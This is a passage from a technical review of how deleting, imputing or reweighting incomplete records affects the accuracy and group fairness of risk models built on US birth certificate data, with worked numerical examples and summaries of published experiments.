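Researchers don't need bounds if they can calculate the true value from the records that remain. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018) calls a quantity *recoverable* if incomplete data allow a consistent estimate of it, meaning one that converges on the true value as the sample grows. Whether a quantity is recoverable depends on an assumed diagram of causes, including the causes of the gaps. Two researchers with the same birth records can therefore disagree about whether a risk is recoverable if they assume different reasons for the blank fields.

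Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020), in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, applied this approach to datasets that lack whole records because of past decisions, such as a loan dataset that contains only people who received loans. They show that error rates calculated for each group from such data do not converge on the true rates when the features that drive the predictions also influence who stays in the data. Complete-case filtering also removes whole records from a birth file.

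The risk itself is sometimes recoverable. Translated to birth records, their results cover three situations.

| Cause of the blanks | Is P(Y \| X, G) recoverable? |
|---|---|
| Recorded predictors or group | Yes |
| An unrecorded factor that affects the outcome only through recorded predictors | Yes |
| An unrecorded factor that affects the outcome directly | No |

Housing insecurity might belong in the last row. It could lead a woman to leave the hospital before staff notice a blank field, and it could raise her risk of preterm birth in ways the certificate does not capture. Even in the first row, dropping incomplete records may not recover the risk given X alone if group affects the outcome directly, as in the late-care example.

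The distribution of the predictors was not recoverable in any of these situations, so the share of each group that a model would flag was not recoverable either. Researchers with birth records are better off here than lenders, because the dropped records still exist and most of their fields are filled in.

Goel and colleagues also tested algorithms meant to make predictions fairer. One, designed to equalize false negative rates between groups, left a gap of 0.6 points on COMPAS training data with missing records but 9.9 points on the test data.

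Dropping incomplete records can also make a correct model incorrect when an unrecorded factor affects both the outcome and which records are complete. Lin and Liu (2026), in *When Listwise Deletion Works*, simulated 20,000 people whose outcome depended on a treatment, a characteristic missing from 25% of records, and a factor that was never recorded. In one version, people with extreme values of the characteristic were more likely to have complete records if the unrecorded factor was high. Their average outcome in the complete records was therefore half a unit too high, and the straight-line model that suited the full population no longer fitted.

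Giving each value of the characteristic its own category restored the correct estimate of the treatment's effect. This would not correct a prediction model, because its categories would reproduce the extra half unit. When completeness depended on the treatment and the unrecorded factor together, none of the methods Lin and Liu tried recovered the effect.

More flexible machine learning does not correct the distortion from dropping incomplete records. *Addressing Missing Exposures in Causal Inference* (2026) distinguishes this problem from model misspecification, because even a method that perfectly learns the relationship among complete cases generally learns one that differs from the relationship in the population.

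### When deletion matches or beats imputation

Imputation is not always better than deletion. In another version of Lin and Liu's simulation, whether the characteristic was missing depended only on its own value. Deletion gave the correct average effect of 1.0, while multiple imputation gave 1.057. Standard imputation assumes that the recorded data explain why values are missing, which was not true in this version.

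Hughes, Heron and colleagues (2019) explain in *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* that dropping incomplete records gives unbiased results in most regression models if completeness does not depend on the outcome after accounting for the predictors. This condition can hold even when people withhold an answer because of what the answer is. If women with little schooling leave the education question blank, imputation based on women who otherwise resemble them may overestimate their schooling. Deletion avoids that error, but the clinic still has no prediction for a woman who doesn't answer.

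Hughes and colleagues note that dropping incomplete records loses little information when the blanks fall on the same records, since a person with almost no predictors recorded adds little to the estimates. Imputation helps most when many fields each have a few blanks on different records. The birth certificate fields Kosko and colleagues used resemble this second pattern, since their blanks overlapped only slightly.

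Imputation is also better when completeness depends on the outcome and other recorded facts. In that case, dropping incomplete records biases the predicted risks, while imputing with a well-specified model that includes the outcome does not. Hughes and colleagues found that completeness was associated with the outcome in their example, a study of 951 people followed from birth, and chose imputation.

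A filter that requires many fields to be complete is unlikely to meet the condition for harmless deletion in every field. The mother's education may be missing because of how much schooling she had, her weight because of how much she weighed, and the month prenatal care began because staff were treating a sick newborn. If completeness depends on the outcome for even one of these fields, then whether a record passes the filter will generally depend on the outcome too. Deletion is therefore easier to defend for a model with three well-chosen predictors than for one with 47.

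Imputation can also harm particular groups. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, describe three reasons why one group's medical records may have more gaps:

- The group has less access to care.
- Guidelines on whom to test come from research on other people.
- Clinicians' expectations about the group affect which tests they order.

Researchers often fill each gap with the average for the patient's own group. This can make the data worse for a disadvantaged group, although it seems fairer than using everyone's average. Jeanselme and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the data which method is better, because the answer depends on the unobserved reasons for the gaps.

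Filling in missing values can also erase useful information. *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) proves that when a model must have similar error rates across groups, every method of imputation lowers the best achievable accuracy in some populations where a blank helps predict the outcome. The loss can come arbitrarily close to 33 percentage points. The theorem shows only that such populations exist, but birth records do have informative blanks, since missing details about the father are associated with lower birth weight even after adjustment.

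## Experiments comparing deletion, imputation and missing-value categories

Researchers can measure the effect of deletion directly by training models on the same data, changing only how they handle missing values, and comparing the results for each group. Most of the experiments below use credit, criminal-justice or hospital data. In some, two methods with nearly the same overall accuracy gave very different results for a minority group.

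### Ways to keep an incomplete record

Suppose a pregnant woman's record lacks her weight before pregnancy. A researcher who doesn't want to delete it has four main options.

| Method | What happens to her record |
|---|---|
| Single imputation | The researcher fills in one value, such as the average weight of all women, the average for her group, or the average of the women most similar to her. |
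| Multiple imputation | The researcher draws several plausible weights, trains a model on each version of the data, and averages the predictions. |
| "Unknown" category or indicator | The model gets an extra field that is 1 if the weight is blank and 0 if it is not. |
| A model that accepts blanks | The training algorithm learns how to treat a blank, for example which branch of a decision tree to send it down. |

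Single imputation is easy but treats a guess as a fact. Tsvetanova and colleagues note that filling every gap with the average ignores differences between people and makes the model's coefficients look more certain than they are. For a yes-or-no field, filling in the most common answer usually means assuming the woman doesn't have the risk factor, much as Kosko and colleagues did with smoking. Multiple imputation keeps the uncertainty. Its usual form, *chained equations*, predicts each incomplete field from all the others in turn and repeats the cycle several times.

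In a linear model with a missing-value indicator, training sets the substitute value. If the coefficient for weight is −0.01 per pound and the coefficient for a blank is −1.5, the model treats a woman with no recorded weight as if she weighed 150 pounds. Training arrives at that number because it best predicts the outcome, so it may differ from the best guess of her weight.

Anand and Dola and Valderrama all deleted records with missing fields before training their XGBoost models. This was unnecessary for those models because XGBoost accepts missing values directly.

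### Deletion against simple imputation

Early machine-learning studies reached mixed conclusions. *Fairness and Missing Values* (2019) found that imputation offered a wider range of trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than deletion, and called ignoring missing values "a rather ugly practice for fairness". Later comparisons were more favorable to deletion. The largest in this area is *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (Bhatti, Sandrock and Nienkemper-Swanepoel, 2025).

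The researchers used data on 1,000 German credit applicants, 45,222 people from the 1994 US census, and the 7,214 defendants in COMPAS, all standard datasets. They removed 50% of the values from one or two fields closely related to the outcome. In one version the gaps were random, in another they were more common in the disadvantaged group, and in a third they depended on the missing value itself. The researchers either deleted the incomplete records or filled the gaps with one of three single-imputation methods. They trained four types of model and tested every model on complete records.

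Deletion most often gave the smallest gaps between groups. Filling in the most common value, or the average of similar people, most often gave the largest. The choice of method made a statistically significant difference in 13 of 18 comparisons of fairness, while the reason the data were missing did so in only 4. Bhatti and colleagues present the gaps between groups as plots, so deletion's advantage is hard to quantify. In the German data, the fairer combinations were also less accurate, but the other two datasets showed no clear trade-off.

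This is evidence against the view that deletion always harms disadvantaged groups. It still fits the theory, because none of the three patterns of missingness depended directly on the outcome, whereas blanks on birth certificates seem to. The test set had no blanks, so the results also don't reflect a drawback of deletion, which is that the model cannot make predictions for people with blanks. Bhatti and colleagues did not test multiple imputation because they know of no established way to combine fairness measures across several imputed datasets.

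Their 50% is far above the 5% to 8% of births that a modest filter removes. They chose it partly because Caton and colleagues (2022) had varied the share of missing values from 1% to 10% and found no significant effect on accuracy or fairness. That finding is mildly reassuring for birth records, but Caton and colleagues removed values completely at random.

*Reproducibility and Leakage-Controlled Evaluation of Machine-Learning Models for Chronic Kidney Disease Classification* (2026) tested deletion on clinical data in which missing fields were strongly tied to the outcome. Deletion removed 60.5% of the records, leaving about 158 of 400. Patients with kidney disease were missing about five times as many fields as the others, so deletion reduced them from the majority to 27% of the sample. The remaining cases were easy to tell apart, and models tied for the top score in cross-validation. Seen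 alone, these results would have suggested that the problem was nearly solved.

### Imputation when one group has more blanks

In work first published in 2022, Jeanselme and colleagues compared ways of filling gaps in medical data. They began by simulating 100,000 people in a majority group and 1,000 in a minority. Two thirds of each group had a disease, which showed up in the first of two measurements for the majority and in the second for the minority. They then erased half of the second measurements for certain people, filled the gaps, and trained a logistic regression. The table gives the minority's AUC, averaged over 100 runs.

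| Whose second measurement was at risk of erasure | Overall average | Group average | Chained equations | Chained equations using group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the minority | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| People with a high first measurement | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| People with a high second measurement | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

The AUC for the whole population was at least 0.97 in every case because the minority was only 1% of it. In the first row, methods whose AUC for the minority differed by more than 0.2 had the same AUC for the whole population.

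No method performed best in every row. In the last row, adding indicators for missing values raised the minority's AUC to about 0.77 for three of the four methods. The group-average results are identical with and without indicators in every scenario, which looks like an error in the tables. In the first row, where missingness was unrelated to illness, adding indicators to chained-equation imputation that used group membership lowered the minority's AUC from 0.80 to 0.69.

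Jeanselme and colleagues proved that filling in missing values with the group average can be worse for a disadvantaged group than using the overall average. Suppose clinics tended to weigh the heaviest women in the group, so its recorded weights average 190 pounds and its unrecorded weights average 170, while the recorded weights of all women average 165. The group average is then 20 pounds too high for the women with missing weights, while the overall average is only 5 pounds too low. The expected squared error is the square of that difference plus the variance of the missing weights, which is the same in both cases, so the overall average has the lower error.

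Jeanselme and colleagues next used MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database, where the gaps arose naturally because doctors don't order every test. They used 67 laboratory tests to predict which of 36,296 patients would die in the week after their first day of intensive care. The average patient had only about 40 of the tests, so they did not try deletion, which would have left almost no one. They assumed the hospital could give priority care to the 30% of patients with the highest predicted risk, and measured the false negative rate as the share of deaths outside this group.

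| Patients | Overall average | Group average | Chained equations | Overall average plus indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 27% | 46% | 31% | 22% |
| Not Black | 37% | 35% | 37% | 30% |
| Private insurance | 44% | 60% | 42% | 30% |
| Other insurance | 34% | 31% | 35% | 29% |

Filling missing values with the overall average made the model miss a smaller share of deaths among Black patients than among others. Filling them with each group's own average reversed this, although the AUC for all patients was 0.74 or 0.75 with both methods. The standard errors suggest that the rates for Black patients are based on only a few dozen deaths, so the increase in missed deaths from 27% to 46% may amount to about seven people. The insurance figures are based on more deaths, and using group averages widened the gap between insurance groups from 10 to 29 percentage points.

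Adding missing-value indicators to imputation with the overall average reduced missed deaths in all four groups and cut the insurance gap to about one point. In intensive care, missing test results partly reflect doctors' judgment, because doctors order more tests for patients they worry about, but blanks on birth certificates don't reflect this kind of judgment.

### What a blank can reveal

Feng and colleagues, who proved that imputation can discard predictive information, also tested ways to keep it. Each method changes the data and then applies an existing algorithm that limits the gap in error rates between groups.

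- The simplest adds an indicator for each field.
- *Affinely adaptive classification* also lets a blank in one field change the weight on the others. If the father's education is unknown, the model might rely more on the mother's.
- *Missing pattern clustering* divides people by which fields are blank and trains a separate model for each cluster, provided that every cluster has enough people from each group.
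- FairMissBag, for models that aren't linear, draws many random samples of the data, adds indicators, fills the gaps in each sample separately, and combines the resulting models.

On COMPAS and census data with values removed artificially, the first two methods did about as well as plain imputation when the missingness was random or depended on recorded values. They did clearly better, especially in accuracy, when it depended on the missing values themselves.

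Feng and colleagues also used a survey of more than 23,000 American high school students that had naturally missing values. The education of the second parent or caregiver was missing for 35.5% of white and Asian students and 51.0% of Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students, a pattern much like that of missing father's education on birth certificates. In predicting math scores, a simple indicator for missing values did slightly better than imputation with one fairness algorithm and clearly better with another. They report the results as curves of accuracy against the gap between groups, and they did not compare any method with deletion.

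Their results favor an "unknown" category for birth records, but in their data the outcome could not have caused a blank, as it can on a birth certificate. *Reevaluating the link between maternal age and stillbirth risk*, a study of US births and stillbirths from 2015 to 2019, found that the mother's education was missing for 14% of stillbirths. It was missing for 1.9% of live births in 2024. A model of stillbirth with an "unknown" category for education would therefore associate a blank with about seven times the risk. Grief and disrupted paperwork after the stillbirth probably explain much of that difference, but at week 20 of pregnancy the model would assign the same high risk to a woman who had merely skipped the question.

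The kidney-disease study raises the same concern, because indicators of which fields were blank predicted the disease with an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 without any medical measurements. The study recommends determining whether such a pattern is a clinical signal or an artifact of data collection.

An "unknown" category can also change its meaning when a hospital changes its forms or habits. In Brussels, blanks about whether newborns had needed help with breathing almost disappeared between 2008 and 2009. In 2008, "unknown" mostly meant that the hospital was busy. The few blanks that remained in 2009 may have described unusual births, in which case a model trained on 2008 data would have predicted the wrong risk for them. Feng and colleagues add that people may deliberately withhold an answer if a blank leads to a more favorable prediction than the truth.

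### Blanks recorded as zeros

All of these methods require the researcher to know which values are missing. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied records in which a missing value looks like a zero. For example, an American county may have data on the mental health care of people with public insurance but not of people with private insurance, so the privately insured appear to have had no visits even if they had some. An unticked box on a birth certificate creates the same problem, because it can mean either "no" or "not recorded".

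One of their experiments used birth records from a private dataset on newborns and their families, provided by a US county. They built a model similar to the one used by Hello Baby, a program in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that offers voluntary support to families at high risk of having a child removed by protective services. They trained the model once on the data as recorded and again after setting the behavioral health fields to zero for every mother not on Medicaid. The model did not use insurance or race as a predictor.

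With the extra zeros, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often when the county selected no more than 10% of families. It also selected Black families more often, because they were more likely to be on Medicaid. The true effect of under-reporting could be larger, because some privately insured mothers' records were probably already incomplete. Leaving out the behavioral health fields reversed the disparity for Medicaid families but markedly increased the selection of Black families when the county selected fewer than about 7% of all families.

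Akpinar and colleagues tested deletion and multiple imputation on public datasets, including COMPAS, after replacing up to 90% of one group's values in a field with zeros. As nobody can tell a false zero from a true one, they deleted or imputed all of them. In the COMPAS test, the field was the number of earlier convictions:

- Deleting every record with a zero recovered the correct coefficients, as theory predicts, but it increased the disparity. The model still had to score people whose records contained false zeros, and it had not learned to rely on other fields instead.
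- Multiple imputation replaced many true zeros with positive numbers, which reversed the disparity.

Their own correction estimates how often the field is reported, adjusts training for the missing share, and then replaces each zero with the average true value among people recorded as zero. If the recorded average is 1.2 visits, 80% of values are reported, and 70% of records show a zero, the replacement is 1.2 × (1/0.8 − 1) / 0.7, or about 0.43 visits. On COMPAS, the correction considerably reduced the disparity with no visible loss of accuracy. It depends on a good estimate of the reporting rate, and they have not tried it on the birth records.

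### Imputing race

Race is a special case because researchers often need it to measure a model's performance even when the model doesn't use it. Zhang, Kissin and colleagues (2024), in *Multiple Imputation of Missing Race/Ethnicity Information*, tested imputation on the CDC's fertility treatment register, which lacked race or ethnicity for 34.7% of 413,025 patients from 2016 to 2018.

In one experiment, researchers started with 132,202 patients whose race was known, from clinics with few gaps in their data. They erased race for about 32% of these patients, matching the pattern of missing values in the full register. They then imputed it 20 times from 32 facts about each patient plus her state and the racial makeup of her zip code, and repeated the whole procedure 50 times. The imputed race was correct for 94.8% of white patients, 90.8% of Black patients, 82.1% of Asian patients and 81.0%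 of Hispanic patients. It was correct for only 40.0% of patients of two or more races and 33.3% of Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients.

The next table gives stillbirths as a share of pregnancies, for the 80,068 treatment cycles in this group that led to a pregnancy.

| | True rate | After deletion | After imputation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.52% | 0.42% | 0.54% |
| Black | 1.75% | 1.62% | 1.57% |
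| Hispanic | 0.99% | 0.81% | 0.97% |
| Asian | 0.45% | 0.41% | 0.43% |
| Black rate minus white rate, in points | 1.23 | 1.20 | 1.03 |
| Black rate relative to white rate | 3.34 | 3.88 | 2.90 |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that imputation is generally better than deletion, and it was for most groups' own rates. Its advantage was less clear for the gap between Black and white women. Deletion overstated the ratio of their rates by 0.54 and imputation understated it by 0.44, but in percentage points deletion was almost exactly right, while imputation understated the gap by about a sixth.

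Incorrectly imputed race probably explains this. If race was erased about equally often for Black and white patients, the true stillbirth rates among those whose race was erased were roughly 2.0% and 0.7%, but in the imputed data they were 1.47% and 0.78%. Mislabeling women pulls the two groups' rates together, and it would do the same in an audit that relies on NCHS's much cruder imputation of race. *Low Birth Weight Among Infants Born to Black Latina Women* avoided the problem by returning to deletion, excluding births to Black and white mothers whose race NCHS had imputed.

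The imputation worked well partly because it used the outcome. When Zhang and colleagues left stillbirth out, the estimated rate for Pacific Islander patients fell from 2.50% to 1.27%, compared with a true rate of 2.35%, although these figures rest on very few cases. Researchers can use the outcome when they work with completed records, but a clinic can't do so for a pregnant patient because the outcome isn't known yet.

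### A test on the natality file

None of these experiments trained a model on the natality file with and without its "not stated" records and compared the results by group. The closest evidence is about which records deletion removes. The study of maternal age and stillbirth, for example, dropped only 2.5% of all records, but 18% of stillbirths lacked at least one of the facts it needed. The researchers did not impute the missing values because stillbirth certificates record too few other facts.

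For low birth weight the test is practical, because the outcome is almost always recorded. It could work like this:

1. Set aside all births from the latest year as a test set before applying any filter.
2. Using earlier years and only facts known by mid-pregnancy, train the same type of model several times: after deletion, after single imputation, after multiple imputation, with "unknown" categories, and with the blanks left in. Weighted versions of the filtered data could join the comparison.
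3. Train one more model after deleting the same number of births at random. Any difference between this model and the filtered one comes from who was deleted, since both have the same amount of data.
4. Score every woman in the test set. For the model trained after deletion, choose a rule for women with blanks, such as filling in the average, and report their results separately.
5. Compare AUC, calibration and false negative rates by race, source of payment and residence in California, with and without the mothers whose race NCHS imputed.

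There would be enough data. Even without marital status, Kosko and colleagues' filter would have removed about 160,000 singleton births in one year. If 7% of those babies had a low birth weight, there would be more than 11,000 cases.

A second version could start from complete records and erase fields, as Zhang and colleagues did, so that the true values are available for checking. The researcher could erase them both with and without a dependence on birth weight. Comparing the two results would show how much of the harm comes from that dependence.

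A filter that removes 5% of births would probably cause only a small average error. If the women it removes have a 12% risk and the others 8%, a model trained on the others understates the odds by less than 3%. The error could be larger for a model that uses the father's details. If the filter removes 36% of Black mothers, and those removed have a 17% risk while the rest have 13%, the model understates the odds for Black mothers by about 11%.

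## Reweighting complete records to represent the excluded

Deleting incomplete records changes the mix of women in a sample. A researcher can restore the mix without filling in missing values by giving some complete records more weight than others. If half of the rural records are complete, each complete one can count as two rural births. Statisticians call this *inverse-probability weighting*. It gives the right answer only if the women whose records were kept have the same risks as similar women whose records were deleted, and it cannot represent a group with no complete records.

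Machine-learning researchers use a similar word, *reweighing*, for a method with a different purpose. Reweighing changes each group's apparent outcome rate among the remaining records, but it doesn't compensate for the records the filter deleted.

### How to build the weights

Let Z stand for a set of fields that the file records for nearly every birth, such as the mother's age, the number of babies and the length of the pregnancy. The weight of a complete record is

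w = 1 / P(R = 1 | Z)

where R = 1 means, as before, that every required field has a value. The procedure has six steps:

1. Set aside the test births before applying any filter.
2. Using all the remaining records, complete or not, train a model that predicts R from Z. Most researchers use logistic regression.
3. Read off each complete record's estimated chance of being complete, and divide 1 by it.
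4. Cap the most extreme weights.
5. Train the prediction model on the complete records with these weights, so that an error on a record with a weight of 2 costs twice as much as an error on a record with a weight of 1.
6. Build weights for the complete records in the test set in the same way, and use them when measuring performance.

Researchers can easily forget the last step. *ICYM2I* (2025), a paper on models that combine several types of data, stresses that the test set needs the correction as much as the training set. In the earlier example, a filter raised a group's measured false negative rate from 20% to 27%. Weighting the high-risk women by 1.67 and the others by 1.11 brings it back to 20%.

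Capping the weights limits the influence of women whose records are complete despite a very low predicted chance of it. A woman with a 0.5% predicted chance of a complete record counts as 200 births if hers is complete, so a single low-birth-weight baby can noticeably change the results for her group. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization*, a paper on using genetic variants to estimate causal effects, describes the common rule of reducing the largest 1% of weights to the value of the 99th percentile. This makes the estimates steadier, but the capped women then represent fewer births than they should.

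### A worked example

Suppose that a file has 1,000 births and that rural hospitals leave more blanks.

| | Urban | Rural | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Births | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| True risk of the outcome | 8% | 15% | 9.4% |
| Complete records | 760 (95%) | 120 (60%) | 880 |
| Weight of each complete record | 1.05 | 1.67 | – |
| Births represented after weighting | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

The filter lowers the rural share from 20% to 13.6% and the estimated overall risk from 9.4% to 8.95%. The weights restore both. Capping the weights at 1.4 would bring the rural share back up only to 17.4% and the estimated risk only to 9.2%.

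Weighting reduces precision because the results depend more heavily on a small number of records. The *effective sample size* measures this loss as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000² / 1,175, or about 851, so the 880 weighted records are as informative as 851 equally weighted ones. The final analysis also leaves out the incomplete records, even though most of their fields have values. *Analyzing Left-Truncated Samples with the Cox Model*, a paper on survival analysis, gives this omission as the reason weighting generally leads to imprecise estimates.

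With 1,000 births, the correction is hardly worth making. It moves the estimate by 0.45 percentage points, while the margin of error is about 2 points. In a national file of 3.6 million births, the margin of error would be about 0.03 points, far smaller than the correction.

A model that includes rural residence as a predictor doesn't need the weights, because completeness in this example does not depend on the outcome within either group. *Federated Learning with Incomplete Data* (Vazquez, Shen and colleagues, 2026) recommends unweighted complete records in such cases. The weights are still useful for estimating the overall rate, testing a model, and fitting one that leaves out rural residence.

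### When the deleted women had different risks

Now suppose that the 80 rural births with incomplete records had a 25% risk, while the 120 with complete records still had 15%. The true overall risk is then 10.2%, but the weighted estimate stays at 9.4%. Weighting restores the rural women's share of the sample but underestimates their risk, because it applies the 15% risk from the complete records to the 80 deleted births.

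The researcher can avoid this by adding the outcome to Z, because the birth file has the outcome of nearly every deleted birth. Among the rural births, 18 of the 38 with the outcome and 102 of the 162 without it have complete records. The weights become 2.11 for those with the outcome and 1.59 for those without, and the estimate rises to 10.2%. *On the use of multiple imputation to address data missing by design* builds weights this way for medical studies that collect full data on only some participants.

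Adding the outcome can also do harm. Suppose that 1,000 women with little schooling have a 12% risk, and 1,000 others have a 6% risk. The women with little schooling leave the education question blank 40% of the time, regardless of the outcome, and the others always answer. The complete records then give the right risk for each level of schooling. But blanks are more common among births with the outcome, so weights based on the outcome would change risks that were already correct.

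| | True risk | Complete records, unweighted | Weighted by outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little schooling | 12% | 12% | 13.0% |
| More schooling | 6% | 6% | 6.6% |
| All women | 9% | 8.25% | 9% |

The weights fix the overall rate by making every woman's predicted risk too high. Vazquez and colleagues state the general rule that the outcome must be left out of the weighting model if a predictor has missing values and completeness does not depend on the outcome.

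The researcher can't tell from the birth file which situation applies, but can train the model once with each set of weights and compare the predictions for each group. The more the predictions differ, the more the results depend on an assumption that can't be tested with the data.

Weighting with a poor model can be worse than not weighting. *Contextualizing selection bias in Mendelian randomization* tested this with 10,000 simulated datasets per scenario. Weighting removed the bias when the model included everything that affected who stayed in the data. When the model left out a factor that affected both who stayed and the outcome, weighting reduced the bias if the recorded risk factor strongly affected who stayed, but increased it if that effect was weak. Lee, Lessler and Stuart (2011), in *Weight Trimming and Propensity Score Weighting*, likewise found that weights from a wrongly specified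 logistic regression increased both bias and standard errors. Their weights were based on the chance of receiving a treatment, but they have the same mathematical form as weights based on the chance of staying in the data.

Two approaches rely less on a single model. *Doubly robust* methods combine the weights with a model of the outcome, and give a correct answer if either the weighting model or the outcome model is right. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses this approach to estimate how well a predictor works in a population with no recorded outcomes. Vazquez and colleagues instead let several hospitals share their weighting models without sharing patients' records. Each hospital combines the shared models to fit its own data, and the result is valid if at least one of them is right for each hospital. They found that a small set of models works better than a large one with many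 near-duplicates.

The same idea might help with birth records, with states in place of hospitals. The reasons for missing data probably differ between states, so a weighting model that suits Montana could be wrong for Washington. Training a separate model for each state would require the version of the file with geographic detail.

### Matching known totals

A simpler method chooses weights that make the sample match known population totals, without a model of completeness. If the country had 200 rural births and the sample has 120, each rural record gets a weight of 200/120, or 1.67. With a single characteristic like this, both methods give the same weights.

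Setting a separate weight for every combination of race, state and insurance is difficult because six racial groups, 51 areas and four types of payment make 1,224 combinations, and many would have few or no complete records. Researchers usually adjust the weights to match the totals for each characteristic in turn instead, and repeat until all the totals fit.

Suppose Medicaid paid for 400 of the 1,000 births in the example, and the complete records include 310 of those 400. Matching the urban and rural totals raises the weighted Medicaid total to 357. Multiplying the weights of Medicaid births by 400/357 and those of the other births by 600/643 corrects the payment totals but moves the rural total from 200 to 202. Repeating both adjustments once or twice removes that error.

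Matching each total separately does not ensure that the combinations are correct. The weighted sample could have the right numbers of rural births and Medicaid births but too few rural Medicaid births. If the women in that group have the highest risk, the estimated risk remains too low.

The method is most useful when the excluded people aren't in the data at all. For example, a hospital network could weight its patients to match the totals in CDC's WONDER tool. Liu and colleagues use a related technique to work out which characteristics affected who entered a medical dataset. It finds selection probabilities whose weights reproduce a population's known averages. They caution that ordinary weighting makes the unrealistic assumption that researchers have observed every cause of selection. Matching by race, state and insurance makes the same assumption, because it treats women who share all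 three as interchangeable.

Matching by state also requires the geographic version of the natality file. A researcher with only the public file could at least use the breastfeeding flag to match the totals for California and for the rest of the country.

### Groups with no complete records

If a filter requires marital status, no birth to a California resident has a complete record, because state law keeps that field out of the file. The chance of completeness is zero, so the weight, which is one divided by that chance, is undefined. More data or a better model wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues' method assumes that every group has some chance of a complete record, a condition called *common support*.

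The software may not give any warning. The public file has no field for state, so a weighting model trained on it cannot identify California as a group with no complete records. The model would instead give somewhat larger weights to women elsewhere whose age, race and schooling are common in California, such as Hispanic women in Texas and Arizona. All the weights would look moderate and the weighted totals by race would look right, but the sample would still contain no births from California.

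The remedy is to leave marital status out of the model, which would restore most of the births that Kosko and colleagues' filter deleted. The rest are spread across groups of women that also have complete records, so weighting those records can reasonably represent them. Researchers can measure what the model loses without marital status by training it with and without the field on births outside California and comparing the results.

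The same problem arises for women with no father on the birth certificate. If a filter requires the father's age, reweighting the remaining unmarried mothers cannot represent these women, because all the remaining records list a father. The model must either leave out the father's details or treat their absence as a separate category.

### Reweighing

Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, designed reweighing for data that reflect past discrimination, such as an employer's hiring records. Each record's weight depends on the person's group g and outcome y:

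w(g, y) = P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y)

The top of the fraction is how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In one of their examples, four of five men got the job they applied for and two of five women did. The formula gives a weight of 1.5 to each successful woman, 0.67 to each rejected woman, 0.75 to each successful man and 2 to the rejected man. In the weighted data, men and women both have a success rate of 60%.

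That makes sense if the employer treated women unfairly and a model should not learn to do the same. But birth weight is a measurement, and if rural babies really are small more often, a model should predict that. The two methods give different results on the 880 complete records in the original rural example.

| | Inverse-probability weighting | Reweighing |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a rural birth with the outcome | 1.67 | 0.60 |
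| Weight of a rural birth without it | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| Weight of an urban birth with the outcome | 1.05 | 1.12 |
| Weight of an urban birth without it | 1.05 | 0.99 |
| Rural share of the weighted sample (true share 20%) | 20% | 13.6% |
| Rural risk in the weighted sample (true risk 15%) | 15% | 9.0% |

Reweighing leaves the rural share of the data as it was after incomplete records were filtered out. It also gives less weight to rural births with the outcome, the records a model most needs to learn about rural risk. Kamiran and Calders tested their models on unmodified data, which is right for their purpose, but a test set of complete records still needs inverse-probability weights.

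### What reweighing does to errors

Bhatti and colleagues, reviewing earlier work, report that a reweighting algorithm reduced the unfairness caused by missing values, with a small loss of accuracy. This held whether the gaps depended on recorded or unrecorded facts. Three recent evaluations of reweighing give more detail on who gains and who loses, but none used weights to represent people whose records a filter had deleted.

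In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) simulated groups that differed in size and risk. They created 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of six scenarios and trained six types of model with and without reweighing. In every scenario where the groups' risks differed, reweighing raised the false negative rate of the higher-risk group. The table gives the results for logistic regression.

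| Higher-risk group's share of the population | Its risk, and the other group's | Increase in its false negative rate | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.5%, 10% | 6.1 points | 82 |
| 50% | 13.5%, 10% | 3.6 points | 48 |
| 50% | 10%, 7% | 5.3 points | 53 |
| 80% | 10%, 7% | 2.0 points | 20 |

In the first row, the gap in false negative rates between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, but about three quarters of that reduction came from missing more cases in the minority. In a population of 10,000, the model missed about 16 more cases in the minority and about 17 fewer in the majority, so reweighing mostly moved the errors from one group to the other. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every model and scenario.

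The cause is a shift in the predictions. When a logistic regression includes group as a predictor, reweighing moves each group's log-odds by

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g)

where logit p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). This pulls every group toward the overall rate. A large group largely determines the overall rate, so its own predictions hardly move, while a small group's predictions can move a long way.

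The simulated data had no missing values, and the predictors were far stronger than those on a birth certificate, with an AUC of about 0.96. The size of the effect could therefore be quite different in a birth model, although its direction follows from the formula. Ionescu and colleagues note that reweighing may help if a group's cases are under-recorded, as may happen with postpartum depression when clinics screen some women less often. Deleting incomplete records can likewise make a high-risk group's risk look too low. Reweighing by group would then lower that risk further if it was still above average in the remaining records, as it is for low birth weight among Black mothers.

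**Weights found by searching.** In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested whether a genetic algorithm could find better weights than the reweighing formula. The algorithm generates many sets of weights, keeps the best, and combines and alters them over 50 generations. They compared the evolved weights with reweighing and with equal weights on 11 datasets, using a type of model called a random forest. Two of the datasets covered screening for postpartum depression at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles.

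Reweighing did no better than equal weights at balancing performance against fairness on either of the two fairness measures. The evolved weights did better than both, especially when fairness meant that the model gave positive predictions to each group equally often. On that measure, with accuracy as the measure of performance, they beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets. When fairness meant similar false negative rates, they did so only on the two postpartum datasets.

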